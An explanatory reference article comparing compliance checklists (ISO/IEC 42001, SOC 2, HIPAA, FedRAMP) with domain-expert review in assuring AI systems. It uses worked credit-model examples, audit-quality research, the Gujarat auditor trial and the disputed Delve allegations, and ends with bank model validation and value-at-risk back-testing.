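# Domain experts and compliance checklists in the assurance of AI systems: finance, healthcare and cloud security

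## What checklists and experts are each meant to do

AI assurance is the work of establishing grounds for confidence that an AI system does what it should and does no serious harm. A bank that scores loan applications with a model needs such grounds, as does a hospital that buys software to read scans or a government department that moves its records to a cloud service with a built-in AI assistant. Most people who depend on the result never see the work. Buyers read a certificate or a report, while patients and depositors trust that the hospital or bank has checked. Regulators cannot inspect every system, so they also rely on certificates, reports and each organisation's own reviewers.

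The company that builds an AI system, the organisation that uses it, or an outside firm can carry out the assurance. The assurance market is young. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies work in the British market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but the quality of their services is unclear. Technical standards for AI are still in development, and assessors report trouble getting the training data, models and management records they need, sometimes because the client fears exposing trade secrets.

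Regulated organisations have two main ways to assure an AI system. They can use a compliance checklist, which is a fixed list of controls or documents used to judge whether a system or an organisation meets a standard. A control is a single safeguard, such as encrypting data or logging who opened a file. They can also ask a domain expert to examine the system. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field in which the AI will work, as a clinician, a bank's model validator or a security engineer does. How much the expert's opinion matters depends on authority, the recognised power to delay, change or stop a system, and many experts have only the right to comment.

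### The schemes

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management, which covers the policies, people and technology an organisation uses to handle risks to its information. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) groups the 93 controls in the 2022 revision into organisational, people, physical and technological controls. Organisations can choose to have an outside body certify that they meet the standard, and often do so to reassure customers, partners and regulators.

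ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. ISO describes it as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, which includes assessing risks, assigning accountability and improving governance over time. A certificate therefore concerns how an organisation manages its AI and is not a test result for any particular model.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An independent accountant examines a service provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and writes a report that the provider can show its customers. The examination does not lead to a certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. According to KPMG's white paper *SOC2*, the report covers the controls that the provider's own management has put in place to meet the criteria. Two companies with SOC 2 reports can therefore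 have rather different safeguards.

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is a US law on the privacy and security of health information. Its Security Rule requires health plans, most care providers and their contractors to protect electronic patient data. HIPAA has no official certificate. Private firms sell "certifications", but the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does not recognise them. HHS says in *Are we required to “certify” our organization’s compliance with the standards* that certification is not required, and that it can still find a violation at an organisation that has bought one.

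FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses the security of cloud services for US government agencies. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022, according to FedRAMP's timeline. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) states that new rules become mandatory for everyone involved on 1 January 2027. FedRAMP certifies a cloud service, and an official at each agency then decides whether to accept the risk of using it for that agency's purposes.

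The division has caused confusion. When FedRAMP proposed new labels for what it then called authorizations, it explained that some agency security officials had adopted an "authorized" service in the mistaken belief that somebody else was overseeing its security, sometimes without reading the package of evidence. The proposed levels indicated how much assessment material an agency would find in the package and how detailed it was. FedRAMP stressed that they "do not indicate the security of the cloud service overall". A buyer makes much the same mistake by treating an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report as the decision, when it is only evidence for one.

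### Three jobs for an expert

"Expert review" can mean three quite different jobs, and evidence about one of them tells little about the others.

An expert can approve a system before anyone uses it. In banks this is the core of model validation, which means testing whether a model performs as expected for its intended use and where its limits lie. US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review with enough standing behind it to bring about change. The agency official who authorises a cloud service has a similar job. These reviewers have some time, and refusing approval still causes fairly little disruption because nobody depends on the system yet. But they have seen the system only in tests and documents, and may not choose the documents. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), an agency may not require extra material from a certified service unless the agency's head,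 or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP.

An expert can also monitor a system in use. The FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026) describes the revised guidance on bank models that three US regulators issued in April 2026, which covers monitoring as well as validation. FedRAMP tells agencies to keep reading vulnerability information and ongoing certification reports after they have authorised a service. Monitoring lets an expert see how the system behaves in practice, but some of the harm may have happened by the time a pattern shows, and switching off a system that staff rely on daily is harder than never switching it on.

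The last job is reviewing outputs one at a time. A radiologist checks each scan that the software has flagged, or a fraud analyst looks at each payment that a model has blocked. This reviewer can stop a single bad output but usually has no say over the system that produced it. The work is fast and repetitive, and it makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence is reason to reject it. When a hospital says that a clinician stays "in the loop", it normally means this kind of review, which does not imply that any clinician could have refused the purchase of the system.

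### Scope, notice, action

To compare such different kinds of review it helps to break each one into the same steps. The device used throughout is this reference's own:

chance that a review stops a failure = chance the failure is in scope × chance someone notices it, if it is in scope × chance someone acts, if someone has noticed it

Each factor is conditional on the one before, so they can be multiplied without assuming that the steps are independent. The nearest precedent is DeAngelo's 1981 definition of the quality of a financial audit as the joint probability that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this definition as one of the two most cited in their field. Discovering and reporting correspond fairly closely to noticing and acting.

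Scope needs its own factor because, with AI, a review may never look at the thing that fails. For example, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the sentence in the April 2026 bank guidance that excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank may well review its chatbot for other reasons, but under this guidance alone the first factor for the chatbot's failures is zero, however good the bank's validators are.

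Here is a worked example. All the numbers are invented.

| | In scope | Noticed, if in scope | Acted on, if noticed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | about 0.26 |
| Expert | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Suppose a system would have 100 failures if nobody reviewed it. A checklist covers 30 of them. The assessor notices 27, and the organisation fixes nearly all of these because it wants its certificate, so the checklist prevents about 26 failures. An expert's review covers 80 of the failures, but the expert spots only 48 because finding them without a list is hard. Management overrules half of the expert's objections or lets them lapse, so 24 failures are prevented. The expert review prevents about as many failures as the checklist, despite covering far more, because more of them are missed or left unfixed.

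The remedies also differ. If the expert in the example gained enough authority to raise the last factor from 0.5 to 0.9, the review would stop 43 failures instead of 24, even if nobody's skill improved. The checklist would stop at most 30 failures, even with a flawless assessor and a perfectly obedient client, unless it was rewritten. Using both reviews would stop between 26 failures, if the expert stopped only those the checklist also stopped, and 50, if the two never overlapped.

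The formula ignores severity, counting a wrong log setting and a missed cancer as one failure each. It also ignores false alarms, so a reviewer who blocked every system would score perfectly. The factors can also change for a given method. For example, an expert whose objections are always overruled may stop looking so hard. The 0.9 for the checklist assumes that the assessor really examines the controls, and there is some reason to doubt that. The AICPA, the accountants' institute, is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, according to a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page. FedRAMP has also acknowledged concerns about the quality and reliability of SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether controls worked over a period of time.

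### Auditors use judgment and experts use lists

Checklists and expert judgment are less separate than they have seemed so far. The HIPAA Security Rule is a written standard, but HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* explains that it does not dictate specific security measures. The rule requires safeguards that are "reasonable and appropriate" given an organisation's size, its technical capabilities, the cost and the risk. Some of its detailed specifications are "required". Others are "addressable", which means that an organisation may adopt a suitable alternative if the listed measure would be unreasonable, provided it documents why. Someone therefore has to judge what is reasonable, and whoever checks compliance has to assess whether that judgment was sound.

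FedRAMP is also designed to combine checklists with expert judgement. The *FedRAMP Policy Memo*, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in 2024 to reshape the scheme, says that defined compliance procedures can promote "consistency and basic rigor", but that FedRAMP "must be an expert program" that can analyse and validate cloud providers' security claims.

Experts use checklists all the time. In SecurityWeek's *Timeless Compliance*, Matt Honea, the security chief of Hippocratic AI, recalls the 19-item surgical checklist that Atul Gawande and colleagues tried in eight hospitals, where complications and deaths fell substantially. Honea contrasts it with the 300-question questionnaires that companies now send to AI vendors. Half the questions, Honea says, begin with "describe your approach to…", and nobody can tell the answers of a vendor with a mature safety programme from those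 of a vendor with a good technical writer. Honea would keep only questions that a vendor can answer with a log, a configuration file or a test report, and would remove any whose answer could not change the decision. This is a believable practitioner's judgment, but Honea gives no count of the failures that long questionnaires miss.

Reviews differ in how much the standard specifies in advance. An assessor who confirms that a policy document exists has almost nothing to decide, while a validator who chooses which tests to run on a credit model has a great deal to decide. Most real reviews fall in between. It also matters who uses the checklist. In an operating theatre, the surgeons and nurses who read out the items know what a wrong answer means and can stop the operation.

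People disagree about which end of this range represents quality. Rajgopal and colleagues cite survey evidence that individual investors judged a financial audit by the auditor's competence, while audit professionals judged it by compliance with auditing standards.

### Why catch rates are hard to measure

Organisations cannot choose between a checklist and an expert by comparing their catch rates, the share of real failures that each one finds. They can count the failures a review found, but calculating its catch rate also requires the total number of failures, including those that nobody found.

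Accounting researchers have worked on this problem for longer than AI researchers have. A misstatement in a company's accounts is recorded only if someone detects it, so the observed rate depends on both how often companies misstate their accounts and how often they are caught. In a hypothetical example, if 10 percent of companies misstate their accounts and auditors catch a fifth of them, the observed rate is 2 percent. It would also be 2 percent if only 2 percent of companies misstated their accounts and auditors caught them all. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements* proposes using a bivariate probit, a statistical model that estimates the two probabilities separately. Such a model can help, but its estimates depend on assumptions about what drives misstatement and what drives detection.

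Outsiders can occasionally estimate the missing total. *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) summarises a study of stock-option backdating, in which a company pretends to have granted options on an earlier day, when its share price was lower. The researchers used public data to identify companies with a 95 percent probability of having materially misstated their earnings. Only 11.5 percent of these companies went on to correct their accounts, even though heavy press coverage had warned boards of the risk. Corrections were more common where the finance chief had changed since the backdating. The main problem seems to have been failing to act on the misstatements rather than failing to notice them, although backdating is an unusual case and other misstatements may be corrected more often.

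Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so researchers use proxies such as fees, the size of the audit firm or later corrections to the accounts. Rajgopal and colleagues tested 14 such proxies against the deficiencies alleged in 141 enforcement releases by the US securities regulator and 153 lawsuits, and corrected accounts performed best. If most of the misstating companies in the backdating study never corrected their accounts, even the best proxy misses a lot. Rajgopal and colleagues also had no sample of audits known to be clean to compare with the bad ones. There is still little agreement on what audit quality means, which leaves its current state "nebulous", according to Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) in *The State of Audit Quality*.

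Counts of incidents also miss the failures that reviews prevent. If a validator persuades a bank to rebuild a model before launch, no loss appears in the bank's records, and the validator can point only to a delayed project. If a company encrypts its laptops the month before an audit, its clean report suggests that the audit found nothing, even though the audit prompted the encryption.

Assessors can avoid these difficulties by planting the problems themselves, so that they know the total number from the start. FedRAMP did something similar in July 2026, when it emailed the security contacts of its certified cloud services to see who would answer, then followed up with those who hadn't replied and tried other contacts. Ten services, 1 percent of the total, failed, and FedRAMP began steps that could end in the loss of their certification (FedRAMP, 2026). The count is unusually reliable for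 this field because FedRAMP knew which services it had contacted. However, the test measured only whether a provider answers a message from the government, which is a small part of handling a real intrusion.

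## How a certification audit works and where failures pass through it

FedRAMP checked one fact directly when it emailed its cloud providers. A certification audit is less direct, because the auditor mostly reads the organisation's own records and tests a sample of them. This section follows an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, from start to finish.

### From the standard to the certificate

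Experts nominated by national standards bodies wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. Because the standard has to suit a bank, a hospital and a small software company, it sets out what an organisation must have in place, such as a way of assessing AI risks, and leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. It gives no maximum error rate for a credit model or for software that reads scans.

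An organisation that wants a certificate first sets the scope by deciding which departments, sites and AI systems its management system covers. A lender might include its credit model and leave out its customer chatbot. The certificate states the scope, but a customer who sees only a badge on the lender's website could easily assume the certificate covers the chatbot too.

The organisation then assesses its risks and picks controls. An annex to the standard lists 38, among them keeping event logs, recording where training data came from and assessing how a system could affect people. The organisation may leave out a listed control if it gives a reason, and may add its own. It records these choices in a statement of applicability. Its staff collect evidence such as policies, meeting minutes, test results and training records to show that the controls exist and that people use them. The organisation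 must also audit itself and have senior management review the results.

The outside auditor works for a certification body, a firm that the organisation chooses and pays. The audit usually has two stages. The auditor first reads the documents to see whether the organisation is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. If the auditor finds a major departure from the standard, the organisation must correct it before it can get a certificate. Someone at the certification body who did not carry out the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance visit at least once a year and another full audit at the end.

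Sampling keeps the cost of an audit down but misses some problems. Suppose a company must record a human review of every disputed AI decision, and 5 percent of these records are false. An auditor who picks 25 records at random has a 28 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 25) of seeing only good ones. If 1 percent are false, the chance is 78 percent. The same sample would almost certainly reveal that half the staff ignored a procedure. Sampling is therefore better at detecting general neglect than rare failures, which are even harder to detect if the company chooses which records the auditor sees.

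SOC 2 follows a similar path but ends in an accountant's opinion. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report covers a period, often three months to a year. Jeff Brown, an adviser at the security research firm IANS, stresses in its *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that a Type II report concerns particular controls during a limited period and was never a guarantee of security. A Type II report does have the advantage over an ISO certificate of listing the auditor's tests and their results.

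An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organization manages AI, not the outputs of any one model, so the auditor would normally check that the lender tested its credit model, that someone responsible approved the results and that staff dealt with any problems. The auditor does not have to rerun the tests or know enough about lending to judge whether they were the right ones.

### A credit model that meets every control

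A certified organisation can comply fully and still have a failing model, as this example with invented numbers shows. A lender trains a model on past borrowers, 90 percent of them salaried and 10 percent self-employed. The model works well for salaried people, and 3 percent of those it approves default within a year. It has no data on how self-employed people's incomes vary from month to month, and 9 percent of the self-employed people it approves default. The overall default rate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 percent, under the lender's limit of 5 percent.

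The lender has documented its training data, tested the model before launch and assessed its effects on applicants. A named manager is responsible for the model, the software logs every decision, and a committee reviews the one-year default rate each quarter. The auditor finds all of this in order.

Then the lender signs a deal with an app for delivery drivers, and half of its new borrowers are self-employed. The default rate on new loans becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6 percent, although nobody has changed the model. At 1,000 loans a month, each month's lending leads to 24 extra defaults. The committee sees nothing unusual, because its figures cover only loans that are at least a year old. By the time it has a full year's results for the first month of the new lending, the lender has made twelve months of such loans, with 288 extra defaults among them. Many of those borrowers would have been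 better off if the lender had refused them.

A credit specialist would probably have compared the new borrowers with the old ones, without waiting for anyone to default. One common measure is the population stability index. For each group, it multiplies the change in the group's share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. Here the index is about 0.88, and lenders often treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift.

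ISO/IEC 42001 requires monitoring but lets the organisation choose what to measure, so a lender that monitors only defaults can comply. The standard also requires a new risk assessment when a significant change occurs. The lender decides whether a new sales channel counts as one, and if its managers think of the app deal as marketing, they may never ask. A good auditor might raise the question, but an auditor who doesn't has still done the job the standard describes.

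### Gaps in the standard itself

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) counted gaps of this kind in three older US security standards: Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Publication 1075, which protects federal tax information; PCI DSS, which protects payment card data; and NERC CIP 007-6, one of a family of standards for the North American power grid.

Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security took part, and at least three of them read each standard line by line. They assumed that an organisation did exactly what the text required and nothing more, and each logged every passage that would leave such an organisation insecure. They then compared notes and dropped any issue they did not all agree on. They rated the risk of each remaining issue by combining the probability of trouble with its likely severity. Of the 148 issues, they rated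 3 as extremely high risk, 25 as high, 60 as moderate and 60 as low.

| Standard | Controls | Issues | High or extremely high risk | Missing or vague instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | 309 | 81 | 15 | 41 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 8 | 39 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | 79 | 21 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 | 100 |

Some of the rules made things worse. Publication 1075 required people to change their passwords at set intervals, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. PCI DSS had extra checks that applied only to organisations with certain optional safeguards, such as automated monitoring, so a manager could avoid the risk of failing them by not installing the safeguard. More often, the text left out something important. Technicians restoring a system after an attack did not have to check that the backup was clean. Publication 1075 called for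 a review of access policies after any "significant change" without defining the term or naming who should do it, much the same gap as in the lender's case.

All four of the compliance experts whom Stevens and colleagues consulted had seen auditors use compliance standards as checklists, although NIST, the US standards agency, insists that they were never meant for that. In early 2018, three auditors went through Publication 1075 line by line at New York City's Cyber Command, which oversees security for the city's departments. The compliance team there had spent about four months preparing.

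The same experts judged 49 of the issues. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. The evidence is good for the tax and card standards, where they confirmed 35 of 40 issues. It is weak for the power grid, where the only expert confirmed one of nine and explained that other standards in the same family covered some of the gaps. The researchers deliberately picked more of the high-risk issues for checking, so the confirmation rate can't be applied to the full 148.

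When the experts rejected an issue or thought it unlikely to cause trouble, it was often because their organisations did more than the standard required. In New York, a board of staff reviews every request to change a system, including requests to install software, for its effect on overall security. One city official thought this board essential for containing many of the gaps in Publication 1075. In effect, people who knew the field were making up for gaps in the checklist. According to *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), organisations that provide essential services add their own measures because of such gaps, real or perceived.

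Correcting a standard is slow. Stevens and colleagues found no established way to report a flaw in any of the three standards. They tried to reach the IRS nine times in three months and got only automated replies. The card industry's standards council was more receptive and changed a section on network boundaries in its draft of the next version.

ISO/IEC 42001 may have gaps at a different rate from the older standards. It prescribes far less, so there are fewer places for a bad rule like the one on passwords. However, about two-thirds of the issues in the older standards were missing or vague instructions, and a standard written for every kind of organisation and AI probably has more room for those.

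### The auditor's pay

Even a flawless standard needs an auditor who will report what is wrong. The organisation under review usually pays the auditor, whether for an ISO certificate, a SOC 2 report or a FedRAMP assessment, and can hire a different one next time. The best evidence on how this arrangement affects audits comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year randomised trial they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, in western India.

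Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the regulator. The rules included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

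The trial covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules. Plants in this group could no longer choose their auditors, who were instead assigned at random. A central fund paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors getting 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter getting 35,000. The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, so that the researchers could compare the auditors' readings in both groups with independent ones.

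Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat readings showed that 59 percent of plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29 percent of readings as passes.

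The new rules cut false passes by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, where the client no longer hired and paid them and somebody might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, with 39 percent of the particle readings still just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the repeat readings.

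Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 and was only just distinguishable from zero. They had reasons not to cap them, because those plants had a history of violations and gave high readings for other pollutants too. The evidence that reporting became more honest is stronger than the evidence that air and water became cleaner.

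The trial tested all the changes together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had some effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that some of the changes would do little alone. For example, a higher fee would not make an auditor honest if the client could still pick a more lenient firm. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the researchers later promoted the findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

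Applying this to AI presents two difficulties. The first is that some audit findings depend on judgment. A second team can check a measurement by taking another sample from the same waste pipe, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a lender's risk assessment is adequate. Rechecking would work best for the parts of an AI audit that have a definite answer, such as whether logs exist or whether a model's test results can be reproduced. The second difficulty is enforcement. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 percent of the plants in the study at least once. A company that fails a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 audit may lose some sales, so even an honest report might have less effect.

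### Fabricated evidence: the allegations against Delve

Independent measurements exposed the false readings in Gujarat, whereas the accusations against Delve rest on a leak and an anonymous accuser, and the company denies them. Delve is a US start-up that sells software to prepare companies for audits. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's website lists ISO 42001 among its frameworks, but the accusations mainly concern SOC 2.

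In March 2026, an anonymous author who claims to work for one of Delve's clients published a post accusing the company of faking compliance (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). deepdelver alleges that clients could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, along with ten default risks and three invented security incidents. The post also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that almost all clients went through two audit firms that approved whatever they received. According to the post, the author's own employer passed its HIPAA review even though a few of its laptops lacked disk encryption.

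According to IANS, an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports found nearly identical wording in 493 of them, down to the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were word-for-word identical in all 259 Type II reports and included a sentence with a word missing.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the accusations and maintains that Delve issues no audit reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently and that clients may choose their own auditor. It describes the ready-made minutes and policies as templates for clients to correct, and says similar wording is normal when companies use the same standard controls. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Karun Kaushik blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign that used fabricated claims and data taken out of context. He also apologised to customers and wrote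 that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company removed some audit firms from its network, stopped any automation that touched the auditors' work and offered free repeat audits.

Delve has a point about the similar wording, because accountants use standard language for their opinions and hundreds of clean reports on similar small companies ought to look alike. Shared grammatical errors suggest that the reports had a common draft, but Delve openly says it gives clients a draft report before the auditor tests anything. The accuser's more serious claim, as reported by IANS, is that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence for them was missing. If that is true, the auditors' opinions were worthless. Delve's accusation that the attacker stole its audit-tracking spreadsheet also supports one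 part of the story, since it implies that the spreadsheet is real.

Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that backed it. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split, and that the investment firm Insight Partners deleted posts about its stake before restoring the main one. Investors can leave for many reasons, so none of this establishes fraud. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, still described the allegations as unproven in late May. Clarence Chio runs a company that helps businesses vet their suppliers, so a loss of faith in SOC 2 reports would help its sales. The introduction to his article wrongly calls Delve an auditor, which matters because the dispute is about whether Delve was doing the auditors' job.

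The accuser, deepdelver, also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. According to the post, Delve first asked for $15,000 and settled for $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certification and 200 hours of security testing included. Even if both audits were free, that would be only $30 an hour for the testing. As in Gujarat, the price should have made buyers suspicious, but a client that needs a report to close a sale has little reason to complain that the audit was too easy. The client's own customers do have a reason to complain, but they did not choose the auditor and usually see only the finished report.

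### What a sound audit does well

Checklists are still useful because a good audit covers every item on the list, including the dull ones. An expert who chooses what to examine may spend a week on an interesting weakness in a model and never ask whether anyone has tested the backups. An auditor with a checklist has to ask that question at every company.

An audit also takes little work per control. A visiting team of one to three people can audit a company against PCI DSS, which has 851 controls. Compliance can take much more work within the organisation itself, and one that worked with Stevens and colleagues had a tenth of its staff working only on compliance. Much of this work is preparation for the audit, and some of it achieves little if the organisation neglects its security again after the auditor leaves.

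An audit leaves a written record in a standard form, which lets other people check the auditor. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could expose false readings because everyone measured the same pollutants at the same points by the same method. People could spot the similarities between the Delve reports because there were hundreds of documents with the same structure to compare. If 494 experts had each given a client a private opinion in their own words, an outsider would have had much more trouble finding a pattern.

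Checklists probably help most where there is no expert. A clinic with no security engineer or data scientist can learn from a standard that it needs access logs, tested backups and a named person responsible for each AI system. This does not establish that certified organisations suffer fewer breaches, but a minimum matters to those that would otherwise do less. The power-grid expert in Stevens and colleagues' study had audited some facilities that went beyond the standard and others that did exactly what it required. At the second kind of facility, better protection depends on improving the standard. The card council's draft change on network boundaries would extend the rules from the part of a network that holds card data to the whole network, including at companies where no one on staff could have spotted the problem with the narrower boundary.

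## How bank validators and examiners challenge a model

Large banks employ specialists, called model validators, to look for weaknesses in the models that their colleagues build. Examiners work for the government agencies that supervise banks, and they check whether a bank manages its models well. Validators may be able to stop a launch, but the bank pays their salaries. Examiners don't depend on the bank for pay, but they see much less of each model and often arrive after the bank has started using it.

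In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on model risk management known as SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the central idea of effective challenge.

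### Expertise, independence and standing

The agencies define effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate the risk in a model and bring about appropriate changes, from the model's development to its monitoring. These experts must have the knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

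In the formula from the first section, expertise mainly raises the chance that a reviewer notices a failure, and standing raises the chance that someone acts on it. Independence affects both, because a validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch may not look hard for failures and may not report the ones they find.

A bank can easily meet two of the conditions and miss the third. Suppose a validator has a doctorate in statistics and reports to the head of risk, independently of the traders, but can only add comments to a paper that a committee of senior managers will vote on. The managers are free to ignore the validator's criticism, even when it is good, although the arrangement looks much the same as effective challenge on an organisation chart.

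SR 11-7 described the conditions slightly differently, as incentives, competence and influence. Incentives included pay and the bank's culture as well as separation from the developers. The older wording was arguably better on this point, because a validator can be fully independent and still gain nothing from delaying a profitable model. The 2026 text does mention conflicts of interest between model developers and validators, and it ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to how the bank arranges its departments.

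### Validating a credit model

A bank first has to decide how much checking a model needs, based on the model's purpose and how much business depends on its output. A model that decides which mortgages to approve needs thorough validation, while the bank may only need to list a minor model and watch whether its use grows. The Federal Reserve also advises banks to look at their models together, because several can share a bad assumption or data source and fail at the same time.

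The lender's model in the previous section worked well for salaried borrowers but badly for self-employed ones. A validator could have caught this at several points.

The first is the review of conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, the developers' assumptions and judgments, their choice of data and the tests they ran. The validator would ask whether the data describe the people the lender plans to lend to, and could spot the gap in the data on self-employed people before anyone defaulted. Some models, including many in machine learning, have no economic theory to examine. A validator can instead use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to the result, or compare the model's output with another model's.

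Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the lender's model predicted a 3 percent default rate for everyone it approved. In an ordinary month before the deal with the delivery app, the lender approved about 100 self-employed people, of whom 9 later defaulted, compared with the 3 predicted. If the model were right, 9 or more defaults would occur in fewer than one in 200 such months. One month's lending is therefore enough to raise serious doubt about the model, but only if the validator splits the borrowers into groups, because the overall default rate of 3.6 percent would not have worried anyone.

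The third component is ongoing monitoring, which means checking whether a model still performs as it should when products, clients, data or market conditions change. The deal with the delivery app changed the bank's clients, so a validator who followed the guidance would have had a specific reason to re-examine the model. If the model no longer works, the bank can rebuild it, adjust it or apply an overlay, which is a manual correction to the model's output. Here, an overlay might add 6 percentage points to the predicted default rate of every self-employed applicant until the developers have better data.

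Many banks buy models from vendors, which may refuse to reveal the code, the data or the method. The guidance still calls for validation, by the bank's own staff or an outside firm. A validator who can't inspect the model can run the applications of past borrowers through it and compare its scores with their repayment records. This test would also have found the problem with self-employed borrowers. It would not reveal problems with kinds of borrower the bank has never had. For those, the validator has to rely on what the vendor discloses about the data used to develop the model.

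Validation usually comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that a bank may sometimes need a model urgently. In that case the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restrictions, such as a cap on how much it may lend based on the model's output. The exception is sensible, but an impatient business manager can use it to argue for skipping ahead of validation, and a validator with little standing may be unable to refuse even when the need isn't urgent.

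The bank's internal auditors then assess whether the validation process is rigorous and whether staff follow it, without repeating the validation. Written records let them trace each of a validator's recommendations to a response. An outsider can use the same records to see how often managers overrule the validators.

### What a validator adds to a fixed rule

Validators also work with fixed rules, and one of the oldest shows what their judgment adds. It tests value-at-risk, a bank's estimate of how much it could lose on its trading. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99 percent level is $10 million, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators from many countries, published a back-test that counts these larger losses, called exceptions, over 250 trading days, about a year.

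A correct model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. The committee set a green zone of up to 4 exceptions, a yellow zone of 5 to 9 and a red zone of 10 or more. In the red zone, the factor that converts the bank's value-at-risk into a capital requirement rises by a third. If exceptions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each result. The table compares a correct model with a faulty one that has exceptions on 2 percent of days, twice as often as it should.

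| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Correct model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | under 0.1% | 3% |

A correct model therefore leaves the green zone about 11 percent of the time, while the faulty one stays in it about 44 percent of the time. Suppose 100 banks take the test and 20 have the faulty model. About 80 banks land in the green zone, and 9 of them have the faulty model. Of the 20 or so outside it, about 9 have correct models. The rule takes little work to apply and is hard to dispute, but it puts quite a few banks in the wrong zone.

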